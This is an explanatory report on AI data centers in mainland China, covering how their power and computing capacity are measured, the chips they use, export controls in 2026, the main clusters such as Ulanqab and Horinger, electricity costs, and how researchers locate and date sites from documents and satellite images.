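# AI data centers in China: where they are, how much power they draw and how much computing they hold

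## What an AI data center is and how its size is measured

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. Mainland China's AI computing capacity depends on how many of these sites are working, how much electricity each can draw and which chips each uses. Companies and officials give the size of these sites in megawatts, "cards" or "EFLOPS", and converting between any of these measures requires more information.

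In training, thousands of chips process huge amounts of text or other data for weeks or months and adjust a model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The chips must exchange results constantly, so they need to sit close together on a very fast network. Inference means using the finished model to answer questions, write code or do other jobs. A single request uses relatively few chips, so an operator can spread inference over many sites, though requests from millions of users can add up to more hardware than training needs.

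The boundary between one data center and the next is partly a matter of convention. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of the largest sites, counts buildings as one AI data center if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than about 10 km apart), share a hardware owner or facility operator, and run hardware specialized for AI. The buildings need not share a network, so a campus's total capacity can exceed what any single training run there could use.

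### Inside the building

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese one. Chinese sources usually call a chip a "card". A server commonly holds eight chips, and servers are stacked in racks, which are steel cabinets somewhat taller than a person. Switches and optical cables connect the servers.

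Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Fans can remove this heat from a lightly loaded rack. In a dense rack, pumps push liquid through metal plates on the chips to carry the heat to chillers or cooling towers outside. Power arrives on a high-voltage line, often at 110 or 220 kilovolts in China, and a substation beside the halls lowers the voltage. If the grid fails, batteries supply power until diesel generators start. Substations, cooling equipment and generators all stand outdoors or on roofs, which makes it easier to measure a site from above.

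An ordinary cloud data center has most of the same parts, but it mainly runs general-purpose processors on many unrelated jobs (websites, databases, company email), and a typical rack draws perhaps 5 to 10 kilowatts. AI racks draw several times that, and the densest draw more than ten times as much. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which packs 72 chips into one rack, needs more than 120 kilowatts. An AI site therefore has far more electrical and cooling equipment per square meter of floor. Unlike a bank's data center, a site used for AI training can lose power and restart the run from its last saved copy, so some developers install fewer generators. It can also be a thousand kilometers from any user. China's East Data, West Computing program, which steers data centers to designated hubs, many of them inland, relies on that freedom of location.

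### Measuring power

IT power is the peak electrical power available to servers and network equipment. A hall that can supply 1,000 racks with 40 kilowatts each has an IT power of 40 megawatts (MW). If cooling, power-conversion losses and lighting add 12 MW at full load on the hottest day, the facility power is 52 MW, which is the load the substation has to carry.

Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the energy the whole facility uses over some period divided by the energy the IT equipment uses. If the hall consumes 288 gigawatt-hours in a year and its servers account for 240 of them, its PUE is 1.2. Peak PUE is the same ratio for maximum capacity, here 52 MW for the whole hall divided by 40 MW for IT equipment, or 1.3. Peak PUE is normally higher because the cooling has to be sized for the hottest afternoon of the year and idles through much of the winter. Dividing the 52 MW by the annual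 PUE instead of the peak PUE would give 43 MW of IT power, about 8% too much.

Load factor is average power drawn divided by maximum capacity. The same 288 gigawatt-hours, spread over the 8,760 hours of a year, average 33 MW, so with a maximum capacity of 52 MW the load factor is 0.63.

These ratios are close to those at real sites. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database, most of them American, have a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of facility power, a ratio of 1.3. Epoch AI estimates that facility power is 20 to 50% higher than IT power, and that average consumption is 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A headline figure of 100 MW could therefore refer to the servers, to the whole facility (in which case the servers get about 77 MW) or to average consumption.

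Rack occupancy rate is the share of installed server racks that are in use. If 6,000 of a site's 10,000 racks are in use, the rate is 60%. It doesn't measure how hard those racks are working, which is one reason it differs from the load factor. Fit-out is the period between the completion of a building and the start of its servers, so a hall completed in March whose servers start in September had a fit-out of six months. From above, a hall during fit-out can look much like a working one.

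Advertised capacity can also include capacity that has not been built. A developer with 200 MW operational, 300 MW under construction and 1,000 MW announced may well advertise a 1.5-gigawatt campus, although less than a seventh of that capacity can be used to run models today. Adding the three figures without saying so is probably the easiest way to badly overestimate Chinese capacity.

### Measuring computing

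Chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing capacity. Capacity is therefore usually given in H100-equivalents (H100e), a measure based on the Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022. To calculate it, Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1.979 × 10^15, and multiplies by the number of chips. For example, 100,000 chips with half the H100's throughput equal 50,000 H100e. "8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers; using fewer bits makes the arithmetic less precise but lets a chip do more operations per second. "Dense" means the figure excludes the doubled rates that vendors quote for a special case in which half the entries in a table of numbers are zero.

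The chips that matter most in Chinese sites compare as follows.

| Chip | Peak dense 8-bit throughput (10^12 operations per second) | H100e per chip | Rated chip power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 400 W |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 700 W |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | about 640 | 0.32 | about 400 W |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,560 | 0.79 | about 800 W, uncertain |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR and 950DT | 1,000 | 0.51 | no firm figure |

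The Nvidia rows give the manufacturer's specifications, while the Huawei rows are less certain. The 910C's throughput is calculated from that of a whole system. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) describes a Huawei machine that links 384 of the chips across 16 racks and delivers 300 × 10^15 dense 16-bit operations per second. That is about 780 × 10^12 per chip, and halving the precision normally doubles the rate. The machine draws 4.1 times the power of Nvidia's NVL72 rack, or around 1.4 kilowatts per chip including switches and optics. It uses 2.5 times as much power per operation as the Nvidia system. Patel and colleagues consider this tolerable in China, where they see a shortage of chips but not of electricity.

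Huawei's newest chips, the 950 series, score below the 910C. According to Epoch AI, Huawei shrank the two logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) from about 665 to about 400 square millimeters each, probably because small dies are easier to make without defects on a Chinese production line. Both 950 variants use the same logic dies but have different memory. The 950PR has slower memory and suits prefill, the stage of inference in which the model processes the prompt. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has memory that moves data two and a half times as fast, which helps with decode, the stage in which the model generates its answer piece by piece.

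The main weakness of H100e is that it ignores memory. Nvidia reduced the H20's arithmetic speed to fit under American export limits but left it with faster memory than the H100, so it is much better at inference than its rating of 0.15 H100e suggests. H100e probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips, which Epoch AI expects to do worse in practice because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. H100e is still the best common scale available, but it does not measure useful work done.

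Chinese announcements tend to give computing capacity in EFLOPS, a unit equal to 10^18 arithmetic operations per second. The number of chips this implies depends on the number format, which is missing from the announcements. Reaching 100 EFLOPS takes about 50,000 H100s if the operations are 8-bit, about 100,000 if they are 16-bit (FP16), and about 1.5 million if they are ordinary 32-bit (FP32). An announcement of "100 EFLOPS" without a format is therefore uncertain by a factor of thirty, and it may also count chips that have not arrived.

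### Why 100 MW, 100,000 cards and 100 EFLOPS are different claims

A site's power capacity in megawatts limits how much hardware it can run, but sites with the same capacity can use different chips. Epoch AI estimates that a whole data center draws roughly twice the combined rated power of its chips. By that estimate, 100 MW of facility power could support about 125,000 H20s, equivalent to some 19,000 H100e, or about 71,000 H200s, equivalent to 71,000 H100e. The H200s would provide almost four times as much computing power.

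The number of cards in a data center doesn't determine its computing capacity or power draw, because both also depend on the type of card. A hundred thousand H20s equal 15,000 H100e and, by the same rule, need about 80 MW, while the same number of H200s equal 100,000 H100e and need about 140 MW. A figure of 100 EFLOPS, even when the number format is known, gives the computing capacity but not the power draw. Reaching it at 16 bits would take about 128,000 Ascend 910Cs, which use far more electricity for the same computing than Nvidia's recent chips.

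American sites show the same effect, and the data on them are better. The largest AI data center by IT power in Epoch AI's database is Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100e. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has less power (946 MW) but more computing (1,112,000 H100e). Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips, while SpaceXAI mostly buys from Nvidia. Computing per megawatt is likely to vary more between sites in China, where H20s, several generations of Ascend chips and smaller domestic brands are all in use.

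### Who is at a site

The landlord, chip owner and model developer in a single data hall can be three different companies. The landlord owns or leases the land, puts up the building and supplies power and cooling. Chinese landlords include VNET, GDS and Chindata. The chip owner buys and installs the servers. The major chip owners are Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance (the parent of TikTok) and the state telecom operators China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. The model developer uses the chips, often by renting them. For example, a startup could train its model on Alibaba's servers in a hall owned by VNET.

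One company often has several roles. Alibaba develops the Qwen models and also rents out computing. Huawei designs chips, runs a cloud service and trains its own models. The telecom operators tend to own both buildings and servers. The company name on a data center is therefore not enough to tell which role the company plays there.

A data center's landlord reports megawatts or racks to its investors, the owner of the chips advertises cards or EFLOPS, and the AI developer, if it discloses anything, gives the chip-hours a training run used. Three announcements can therefore describe one building, and a careless tally will count it three times. Epoch AI avoids this in its ownership estimates by crediting rented computing to the cloud company rather than the lab that rents it. Its "China" category includes chips sold to companies based in the People's Republic, wherever the chips are, and excludes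 computing that Chinese firms rent from foreign clouds. Its total for China is therefore not an exact count of the chips located there.

### The export rules in late 2026

The American and Chinese governments both affect which chips these data centers can get. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened part of these restrictions on January 15, 2026. The Bureau, the export-control arm of the Commerce Department, now reviews applications to ship Nvidia's H200 and less powerful chips to China case by case. An independent American laboratory must test the shipments, and China may receive no more than half as much of a product as American customers get, among other conditions. The Bureau still presumes it will refuse applications for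 faster chips, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

Beijing has restricted the H200 more tightly than Washington has. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had received their first deliveries, but that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips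 to China* (2026) reports. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The black market continues, and sellers on the mainland were asking more than 20 million yuan for a server with Blackwell chips.

The US government has also restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule in force since November 19. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is equivalent to only about 760 H100s, and data centers already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a license. Congress may also ban Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months. On December 3, the last lawmaker whose consent was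 needed agreed to attach the ban to the annual defense bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The bill had not become law by December 4.

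## Where China builds AI data centers and why

Most of China's working data centers are in or near its big eastern cities. In September 2026, however, more than half of the country's project pipeline was in the north and northwest, according to estimates by the energy research firm BloombergNEF in The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026). The estimates cover all data centers, not only those for AI. BloombergNEF expects the region to overtake Beijing, Shanghai and the other established centers by 2028, and thinks it could hold a third of the country's operating capacity by 2030.

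### East Data, West Computing

The move inland is partly government policy. A program called East Data, West Computing sends data from the east to computers in the west, where land and renewable power are plentiful. It follows three earlier projects that carry water, electricity and gas across the country. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, first set out the program in March 2020, and Lanzhou, the capital of Gansu province, started a pilot that September. The NDRC proposed a national launch in May 2021, and the government ordered construction to begin on February 17, 2022 (Hanso 2025, *More Than Meets the AI*).

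The program has eight hubs, which are broad regions, and ten clusters, which are the areas within them meant for data centers. Four hubs are Inner Mongolia (with the Horinger cluster), Ningxia (Zhongwei), Gansu (Qingyang) and Guizhou (Gui'an). The Chengdu-Chongqing hub in the southwest has two clusters, Tianfu and Chongqing. The other three hubs surround the richest cities: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei (Zhangjiakou), the Yangtze River Delta (Wuhu, plus a cluster on the edge of Shanghai) and Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao (Shaoguan).

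Official statistics about "the hubs" therefore cover the east as well as the west. CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, reported that China had 1.88 million petaflops (1,880 EFLOPS) of AI computing at 16-bit precision at the end of March 2026, more than 80% of it in the eight hubs. That share doesn't show how much of the computing is in the west, because most of the chips could be in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong.

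New sites in the hubs have to meet targets for efficiency, renewable power and rack occupancy. The 2022 rules set PUE targets of below 1.25 in the east and below 1.2 in the west, when the national average was about 1.5. The Uptime Institute (2025), which certifies data centers, notes that operators in key regions must meet the PUE target to get approval and a license. A PUE of 1.2 in a developer's announcement may therefore just repeat the rule. New data centers must also get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources, but they can do so by buying certificates. The developer website BestHub gives the minimum rack occupancy as 65%, and several western clusters have fallen far below that.

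### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The newer policies deal more with chips and electricity than with location. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reported that by November 2025, new guidelines required data centers with government support to use only domestic chips and to replace foreign chips in unfinished projects. In June 2026, officials were drafting a five-year plan of about $295 billion for a national network of AI data centers running on 80% domestic technology, according to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026). Data centers with local government funding are therefore more likely to use Huawei's Ascend chips than Nvidia's.

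In April 2026 the leadership made the computing network one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside those for water, power, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that more than 70 data corridors now link the main hubs and other key regions. A June blueprint from the energy agencies for 2026 to 2030 encourages wind and solar farms to connect directly to data centers, Che and Baptista reported for Reuters. The agencies' renewable energy plan of July 23 requires developers to plan new data centers together with renewable power projects, the first such requirement, according to DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026). If officials enforce it, new sites should become easier to find, since many will have a wind or solar farm nearby.

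Beijing is also trying to slow some of the building. Large projects now need national approval before construction, according to BloombergNEF. Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026) reported in July that regulators had supposedly circulated limits on which kinds of data centers local governments may build. The worry is overcapacity. *China accelerates data center expansion as the West faces mounting opposition* (Wu, 2026) reports that investment in AI computing reached 728.8 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2026, but only 13.6% of the projects had started operating and 71.6% were still in planning or preparation.

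### The main clusters

The table lists the operators and the latest reported computing total for each cluster. Hanso compiled most of the 2024 totals from a Chinese trade outlet. These totals often lack a number format, and some cover a whole province, so they aren't a reliable way to rank the clusters.

| Cluster | Main operators | Reported computing |
|---|---|---|
| Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | Alibaba, Huawei, Apple, ByteDance, Kuaishou, VNET, UCloud | 190 EFLOPS, no format (October 2026) |
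| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | China Telecom, China Mobile, Huawei, state banks | 291 EFLOPS including Ulanqab, no format (May 2026) |
| Zhangjiakou, Hebei (Zhangbei and Huailai counties) | Alibaba and GDS in Zhangbei; Tencent and Chindata in Huailai | 22.8 EFLOPS, labeled FP32 (2024) |
| Datong, Shanxi | Chindata, ByteDance | No cluster total; ByteDance expansion under construction (2026) |
| Zhongwei, Ningxia | The three telecom operators | 31 EFLOPS at FP16 for all of Ningxia (end of 2024) |
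| Qingyang, Gansu | China Mobile, Kingsoft Cloud | 50 EFLOPS, no format (end of 2024) |
| Gui'an, Guizhou | Huawei, Tencent, Apple, telecom operators | 55 EFLOPS for all of Guizhou, no format (2024) |
| Wuhu, Anhui | Huawei, ByteDance, China Mobile, China Unicom, Sugon | Target of more than 45 EFLOPS by 2027 |

The official total for the Horinger cluster includes the data center parks in Ulanqab, well to the east of Horinger itself. China Daily reported that the combined cluster had 291,000 petaflops in May 2026, including 273,000 for AI. That was nearly all of Inner Mongolia's computing, and the region had about a seventh of the national total. By August its capacity had grown to 363,000 petaflops, almost four times what it had been less than two years earlier, according to Xinhua's *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026).

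Horinger proper is a county just south of Hohhot, the regional capital. China Telecom started work there in 2011, and China Mobile later opened a huge site nearby. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* (around 2024) found that Horinger had mostly attracted state telecom operators and national banks, while private companies preferred Ulanqab. Huawei is an exception. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) put the company's campus there at 81,000 H100e.

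Zhangjiakou, in Hebei, lies between Ulanqab and Beijing. Alibaba opened a large site in its northern county, Zhangbei, in 2016, and GDS followed. Tencent and Chindata have data centers in Huailai county, on Beijing's border, and China Mobile, China Unicom and VNET were building there around 2024. Zhangjiakou's reported computing capacity of 22.8 EFLOPS at 32-bit precision is hard to believe. It would take about 340,000 H100s, far too many for one Chinese city in 2024, so the figure probably mixes number formats or is labeled with the wrong one.

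Datong, in Shanxi province, is outside the ten official clusters, but it has much the same climate as Inner Mongolia and is fairly close to Beijing. Chindata, which makes most of its revenue from ByteDance, opened a very large data center there. Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026* lists a ByteDance expansion under construction across Datong and Ulanqab.

The three western clusters of Zhongwei, Qingyang and Gui'an depend more on the state. Gui'an, in Guizhou, is the oldest, as the province began trying to attract data centers in 2013. Guizhou aimed to increase its computing capacity from 55 EFLOPS in 2024 to 150 by the end of 2025, and Qingyang aimed to double its 50 EFLOPS over the same period. Zhongwei, in Ningxia, has a target of 800 EFLOPS at FP16 by 2027. That is about 26 times what all of Ningxia had at the end of 2024 and more than a third of the AI computing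 that the whole country reported in June 2026. Hanso calls the target seemingly unfeasible, though it appears in Ningxia government documents.

Wuhu, some 300 km inland from Shanghai, serves the Yangtze River Delta. The local data bureau announced in February 2025 that a model from DeepSeek, the developer of some of China's leading models, had launched on Wuhu's computers. This fits the best-known claim about Wuhu, that DeepSeek runs there, but anyone can download DeepSeek's models. The launch therefore needn't involve DeepSeek's own hardware, and it doesn't show where the company trains its models.

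Coastal sites are numerous, but smaller and more scattered. By July 2026 Jiashan, a county bordering Shanghai, had opened the first 15,000 petaflops of a center intended for training AI models, with another 15,000 planned, according to Chen (2026), in *Backlash vs boom*. Farther south, the city of Dongguan announced a 100-billion-yuan computing park on an island, to be completed by 2030. China Telecom is working on a 290 MW second phase of its data center in Shanghai's Lingang district. Shanghai's *上海市2026年度重点行业领域节能监察单位名单*, a list of companies due for energy inspections in 2026, names individual buildings, including a Tencent "advanced AI computing center" and several buildings that belong to GDS and Baosight.

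BloombergNEF ranks the Yangtze River Delta as the most competitive region overall, partly because of its network connections, but expects high electricity prices and quotas on energy use to hold back growth there. Some of the computing that coastal and southwestern cities advertise may be located elsewhere. Chongqing's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), a municipal plan issued in June, aims to have 100,000 petaflops of AI computing available to the city by 2027. Companies are to supply part of it from a base in Xinjiang, in the far northwest.

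### Which clusters hold AI chips

According to official figures, AI accounted for 297,000 of Inner Mongolia's 315,000 petaflops of computing in May 2026, or 94%. Measuring in petaflops exaggerates AI's share of the data centers, because AI chips do far more operations per second than ordinary ones. A server with eight H100s does about 8 petaflops at 16 bits, hundreds of times as much as an ordinary server, so a city could have 90% of its petaflops in AI while most of its racks run websites and databases.

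Petaflops per rack is a better test of whether a data center's racks mostly hold AI chips. A computing center in Horinger that opened in September 2023 has 20,000 petaflops across 672 racks, according to China Daily. That is about 30 per rack, or roughly what four eight-chip Nvidia servers would provide. The state power company Datang has been building a center in Ulanqab that is planned to have 6,000 petaflops across 6,400 racks, or less than 1 per rack. The average for all of Ulanqab is only about 0.4. Part of the gap may come from how racks are counted. Chinese statistics often use "standard racks" of 2.5 kilowatts, so one 40-kilowatt AI rack would count as 16. Even after that correction, Ulanqab's average looks too low for a city where most racks hold AI chips.

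Still, there is good outside evidence that some sites in Inner Mongolia hold large numbers of AI chips, including Huawei's Horinger campus. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that another campus, which ByteDance may be using, holds 123,000 H100 equivalents.

The evidence is weaker for Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei. In May 2025 the Beijing Information and Telecommunication Association, an industry body, put their rack occupancy at 34 to 41%, according to Hanso. The association found that customers often used western data centers for storage, and analysts began to joke about "east data, west storage". A manager at a local data investment company said Zhongwei's data center mainly leased out racks for undemanding work. Some applications couldn't run on western machines, for example because they were tuned for GPUs and the center had only CPUs.

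Tao similarly concluded in November 2025 that the most advanced AI facilities were in the richest cities, while many western sites were still used for general computing and storage. Much of Inner Mongolia's recent growth came after that, and the west may have changed too. Zhongwei, for example, now rewards builders only after they have found customers and installed equipment. But a large announced total in Gansu, Guizhou or Ningxia is weaker evidence of AI chips than the same total in Inner Mongolia.

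### Electricity, climate and land

Data centers in Ulanqab pay 0.32 to 0.35 yuan (about 5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour for electricity. Wang Chaoyang, who manages Alibaba Cloud's data centers, calls this price the most decisive reason for building there. He puts the saving at 5 billion yuan a year compared with other cities, according to Chen's *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub* in the business outlet Yicai. Caixin Global reports the same saving for a 1-gigawatt data center.

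The estimated saving of 5 billion yuan a year is on the high side. A constant one-gigawatt load uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost around 3 billion yuan in Ulanqab. To save 5 billion yuan by locating there, electricity elsewhere would have to cost around 0.9 yuan per kilowatt-hour. At the load factors of 60 to 80% that Epoch AI considers normal, the same price difference would save only 3 to 4 billion yuan.

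Electricity also costs little next to the chips. Epoch AI estimates that VNET's campus has a capital cost of $8.4 billion and 221 MW of IT power. With a peak PUE of 1.3 and a load factor of 0.7, the campus would use about 1.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year. That electricity would cost roughly $90 million at 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, or $240 million at 0.9 yuan. The difference of around $150 million a year is less than 2% of what the campus cost to build and equip. It matters a lot to a landlord who pays for buildings and power but not for chips. For a chip owner, getting a large power connection quickly is probably more important, because idle chips lose value every month.

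Data centers can also get power more quickly in the north. In parts of China, building the grid connection takes longer than building the data center, while the western regions generate more electricity than they can use on sunny and windy days. Alibaba says it can build a data center in Ulanqab from prefabricated modules in 100 days, compared with the usual six to twelve months.

Cold weather reduces the electricity needed for cooling. Ulanqab's average annual temperature is 4.3 °C, and VNET's center there uses outdoor air for cooling nearly ten months a year. The operator of a 672-rack center in Horinger, where the average is 7 °C, told China Daily that its running costs were two-thirds lower than those of similar centers in Beijing. Land is also cheap, and VNET has planned a 73-hectare cluster in Ulanqab.

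Local governments also offer subsidies. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly cut electricity prices by up to 50% for large data centers that use domestic chips, according to Tao. The discount offsets much of the extra cost of running those chips, which use more power than Nvidia's. At half price, Huawei's CloudMatrix would cost about 25% more to power than an Nvidia system doing the same computing, instead of 150% more.

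Subsidies have also encouraged the construction of data centers in places with few customers. According to press reports that Hanso cites, some local officials exploited the system to get central government funds, and struggling property investors put their money into data centers.

### Why training tolerates distance

The chips used in a training run have to be close to one another, but they can be far from the developer and the users because no one is waiting for an answer.

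Training also requires moving relatively little data. A developer in Beijing might train a model on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. At about four bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes, which would take less than six days to send over a 1-gigabit-per-second line. A finished model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, is 2 terabytes and would take about four and a half hours to send back. Between the two transfers, the training run can continue for months with hardly any traffic.

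Inference sends small messages back and forth all day, and how much network delay matters depends on the product. A chatbot takes seconds to write an answer, so a few hundredths of a second on the network make no practical difference. The same delay matters in self-driving cars, online games and high-speed trading. Delays also add up when a program makes many requests one after another. For example, 200 such requests over a link with a 30-millisecond round trip add 6 seconds.

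Ulanqab is close enough to Beijing for most of this work. The round trip between the cities takes 4.2 milliseconds on Ulanqab's direct cables, according to Beijing Review's *How a remote steppe in Inner Mongolia became the beating heart* (2026). Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in glass fiber, so that delay corresponds to about 420 km of cable each way. The distance to Beijing is 240 to 350 km, depending on the source, so little delay is left to remove.

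Connections to the farther clusters are worse as well as longer. Data from Qingyang goes west to Lanzhou, then southeast to Xi'an, and then toward the coast. Bandwidth is also expensive. A private line of 1 gigabit per second rents for about 160,000 yuan a month, and network charges can make up 75% of the cost of some computing tasks. For a job that moves a lot of data, such as processing video, these charges could cancel out the savings on electricity.

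Wang expects training to keep moving west for cheap energy and inference to move east toward users. Inner Mongolia only partly fits this pattern. Li and Yuan (2026) report in *Inner Mongolia flexing green computing, AI biz strengths* that more than 60% of the region's computing capacity serves Beijing, including work that is sensitive to delay. An AI data center there could be doing training or inference, and an outsider can't tell which from its location alone.

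### How Ulanqab grew

Ulanqab, a city of under 2 million people then known mainly for potatoes, began talks with Huawei about a cloud data center in 2013. Inner Mongolia adopted a regional big-data strategy in 2016, and around that time the Shanghai cloud company UCloud was preparing to build in Ulanqab. In 2017 the city government set up its own Big Data Administration and began laying two direct fiber-optic cables to Beijing. The cables were a gamble because the city's industrial park had very few companies to use them.

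Apple signed an agreement for a data center in Ulanqab in 2018, and Alibaba broke ground on one there the same year. Alibaba's first project in the city opened in 2020. According to Caixin Global, demand jumped in late 2023, and Alibaba's buildings there then ran out of room. As AI work grew, Ulanqab overtook Zhangjiakou as the company's largest base. Alibaba Cloud now runs nearly half of Ulanqab's data centers. DeepSeek has advertised for engineers to manage servers in the city, and both it and its rival Z.AI are building giant data centers in the area.

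The totals have risen quickly:

| Date | Reported total |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | 31 data centers "settled" in the city |
| End of 2025 | 84 projects, more than 500 billion yuan of investment |
| October 2026 | 109 projects signed, more than 700 billion yuan of investment |

*31 data centers settle in 'Grassland Cloud Valley'* (China Daily, 2024) gives the January 2024 count, and *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes* (Zhang, 2026) gives the latest. A signed project may not have been built yet, so the number of racks is a better measure of what exists. Developers had built 720,000 racks by October 2026, of which 460,000 were in operation. The other 260,000, more than a third of the total, were presumably being fitted out or waiting for customers. Another 22 projects were under construction in the city's main high-tech zone, with nearly 30,000 workers on site.

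The investment total gives a rough idea of how much power the signed projects might eventually need. Epoch AI's estimate for VNET's campus is about $38 million per megawatt of IT power, including chips. At that rate, the total of 700 billion yuan (roughly $105 billion) would pay for about 2.8 gigawatts. If the total covers only buildings and electrical equipment, as in some Chinese announcements, it would pay for several times as much capacity.

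Ulanqab has 190,000 petaflops of computing capacity, more than 90% of it for AI, by the local government's count. Inner Mongolia's figures fit the national series, which uses 16-bit operations, so Ulanqab's probably use them too. That would give the city at least 170,000 H100e. Subtracting Epoch AI's estimate for VNET's campus leaves only about 50,000 for everyone else, including Alibaba, which seems too few. Either the official count is out of date or Epoch AI's estimate is too high.

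## Finding a site and dating its construction

Official totals for a cluster don't show which buildings hold AI chips or when those chips started working. Outside researchers work this out by combining Chinese documents with satellite images, and they usually need a document first. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a trained imagery analyst concludes that satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. The images work much better for following construction at a known site.

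### From a lead to a series of images

Finding a site starts with a lead, such as a company announcement, a news report or an entry in a commercial directory, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. For Huawei's campus in Horinger, a lead was available as soon as construction began. China Daily's *Huawei cloud data center starts up in Hohhot* (2023) covered the groundbreaking ceremony on October 8, 2023, and gave the name of the development zone, the land area (398 hectares) and the planned capacity of more than a million servers.

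The next step is finding an approximate location. The name of the zone in Horinger narrows the search to a small area, but many leads are vaguer. Data Center Map's directory entry *VNET Ulanqab Super Intelligent Computing Flagship Base* places the site only "within Ulanqab", a city that covers about 54,000 square kilometers. The same directory's *VNET Huailai Campus* puts that campus 24 km from a railway station, and a circle of that radius covers about 1,800 square kilometers. The entry also puts the campus about 3 km from the Beijing-Tibet Expressway, so an analyst can start with the few places where the road passes roughly 24 km from the station.

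The analyst then looks through free satellite images for a construction site of the right size and age. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days at 10 meters per pixel. Huawei's 398 hectares cover about 40,000 of those pixels, enough to show bare earth, foundations and new roofs. Dates help confirm the match. In Horinger, crews began clearing land in three zones right after the ceremony. In Ulanqab, crews began clearing VNET's Bayin site in late March 2024, when the company announced its agreement with the city government.

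Knowing what a company's other buildings look like also helps. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers found a large area of freshly cleared land there and matched the buildings to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. If searching the images fails, they use AI tools to look for a document with a more precise address.

Sentinel-2 images aren't sharp enough to confirm that a building is an AI data center. A cooling fan 2 meters across is a fifth of a pixel wide in a Sentinel-2 image, but almost seven pixels wide in a commercial image at 30 centimeters per pixel. Epoch AI buys such commercial images from companies like Airbus and Vantor, and can also order a new image of a particular place. Recent images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, which limits how many a research group can buy. Epoch AI's pages list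 seven high-resolution images for Horinger, four for VNET's campus and two for Alibaba's campus in Zhangbei.

Coordinates need particular care in China because Chinese maps use an official coordinate system that can shift positions by several hundred meters. In Horinger, an error of that size could point to another owner's building. Baxtel's *Huawei*, an entry in another directory, lists at least eight other data centers within about 750 meters of Huawei's campus there, seven of them owned by banks.

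Once researchers are certain of the location, they put the images in date order to follow the construction from cleared land to foundations, a steel frame, a roof and walls, and finally cooling and power equipment. Free images are sharp enough to date the early stages, but dating the installation of equipment requires sharper ones. The resulting dates can contradict a developer's. In the United Arab Emirates, the developer Khazna announced on April 21, 2025 that the "steel structures" of its Ajman data center were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished in an image from April 3, and that the steel was at best nearly complete in August.

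### Chinese documents and what they contain

A signing ceremony is often the earliest lead on a site, but also one of the least reliable. On January 13, 2026, Zhongjin Data signed an agreement with Huailai county for a computing park in the town of Sangyuan. The trade site Seetao reported a planned investment of about 8 billion yuan and roughly 360 MW of IT power. That is enough to start watching Sangyuan, but it doesn't show that anything has been built there.

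A groundbreaking is somewhat better evidence than an announcement, since work has supposedly begun. For the state power company Datang's center in Ulanqab, the news site Huanqiu named the industrial park and gave the plot size (100 mu, or 6.7 hectares), the number of phases and the planned number of racks. Databases built from news reports and company announcements can mix announced projects with those that have broken ground. The database behind Sinocities' maps, for example, includes projects that had not yet broken ground.

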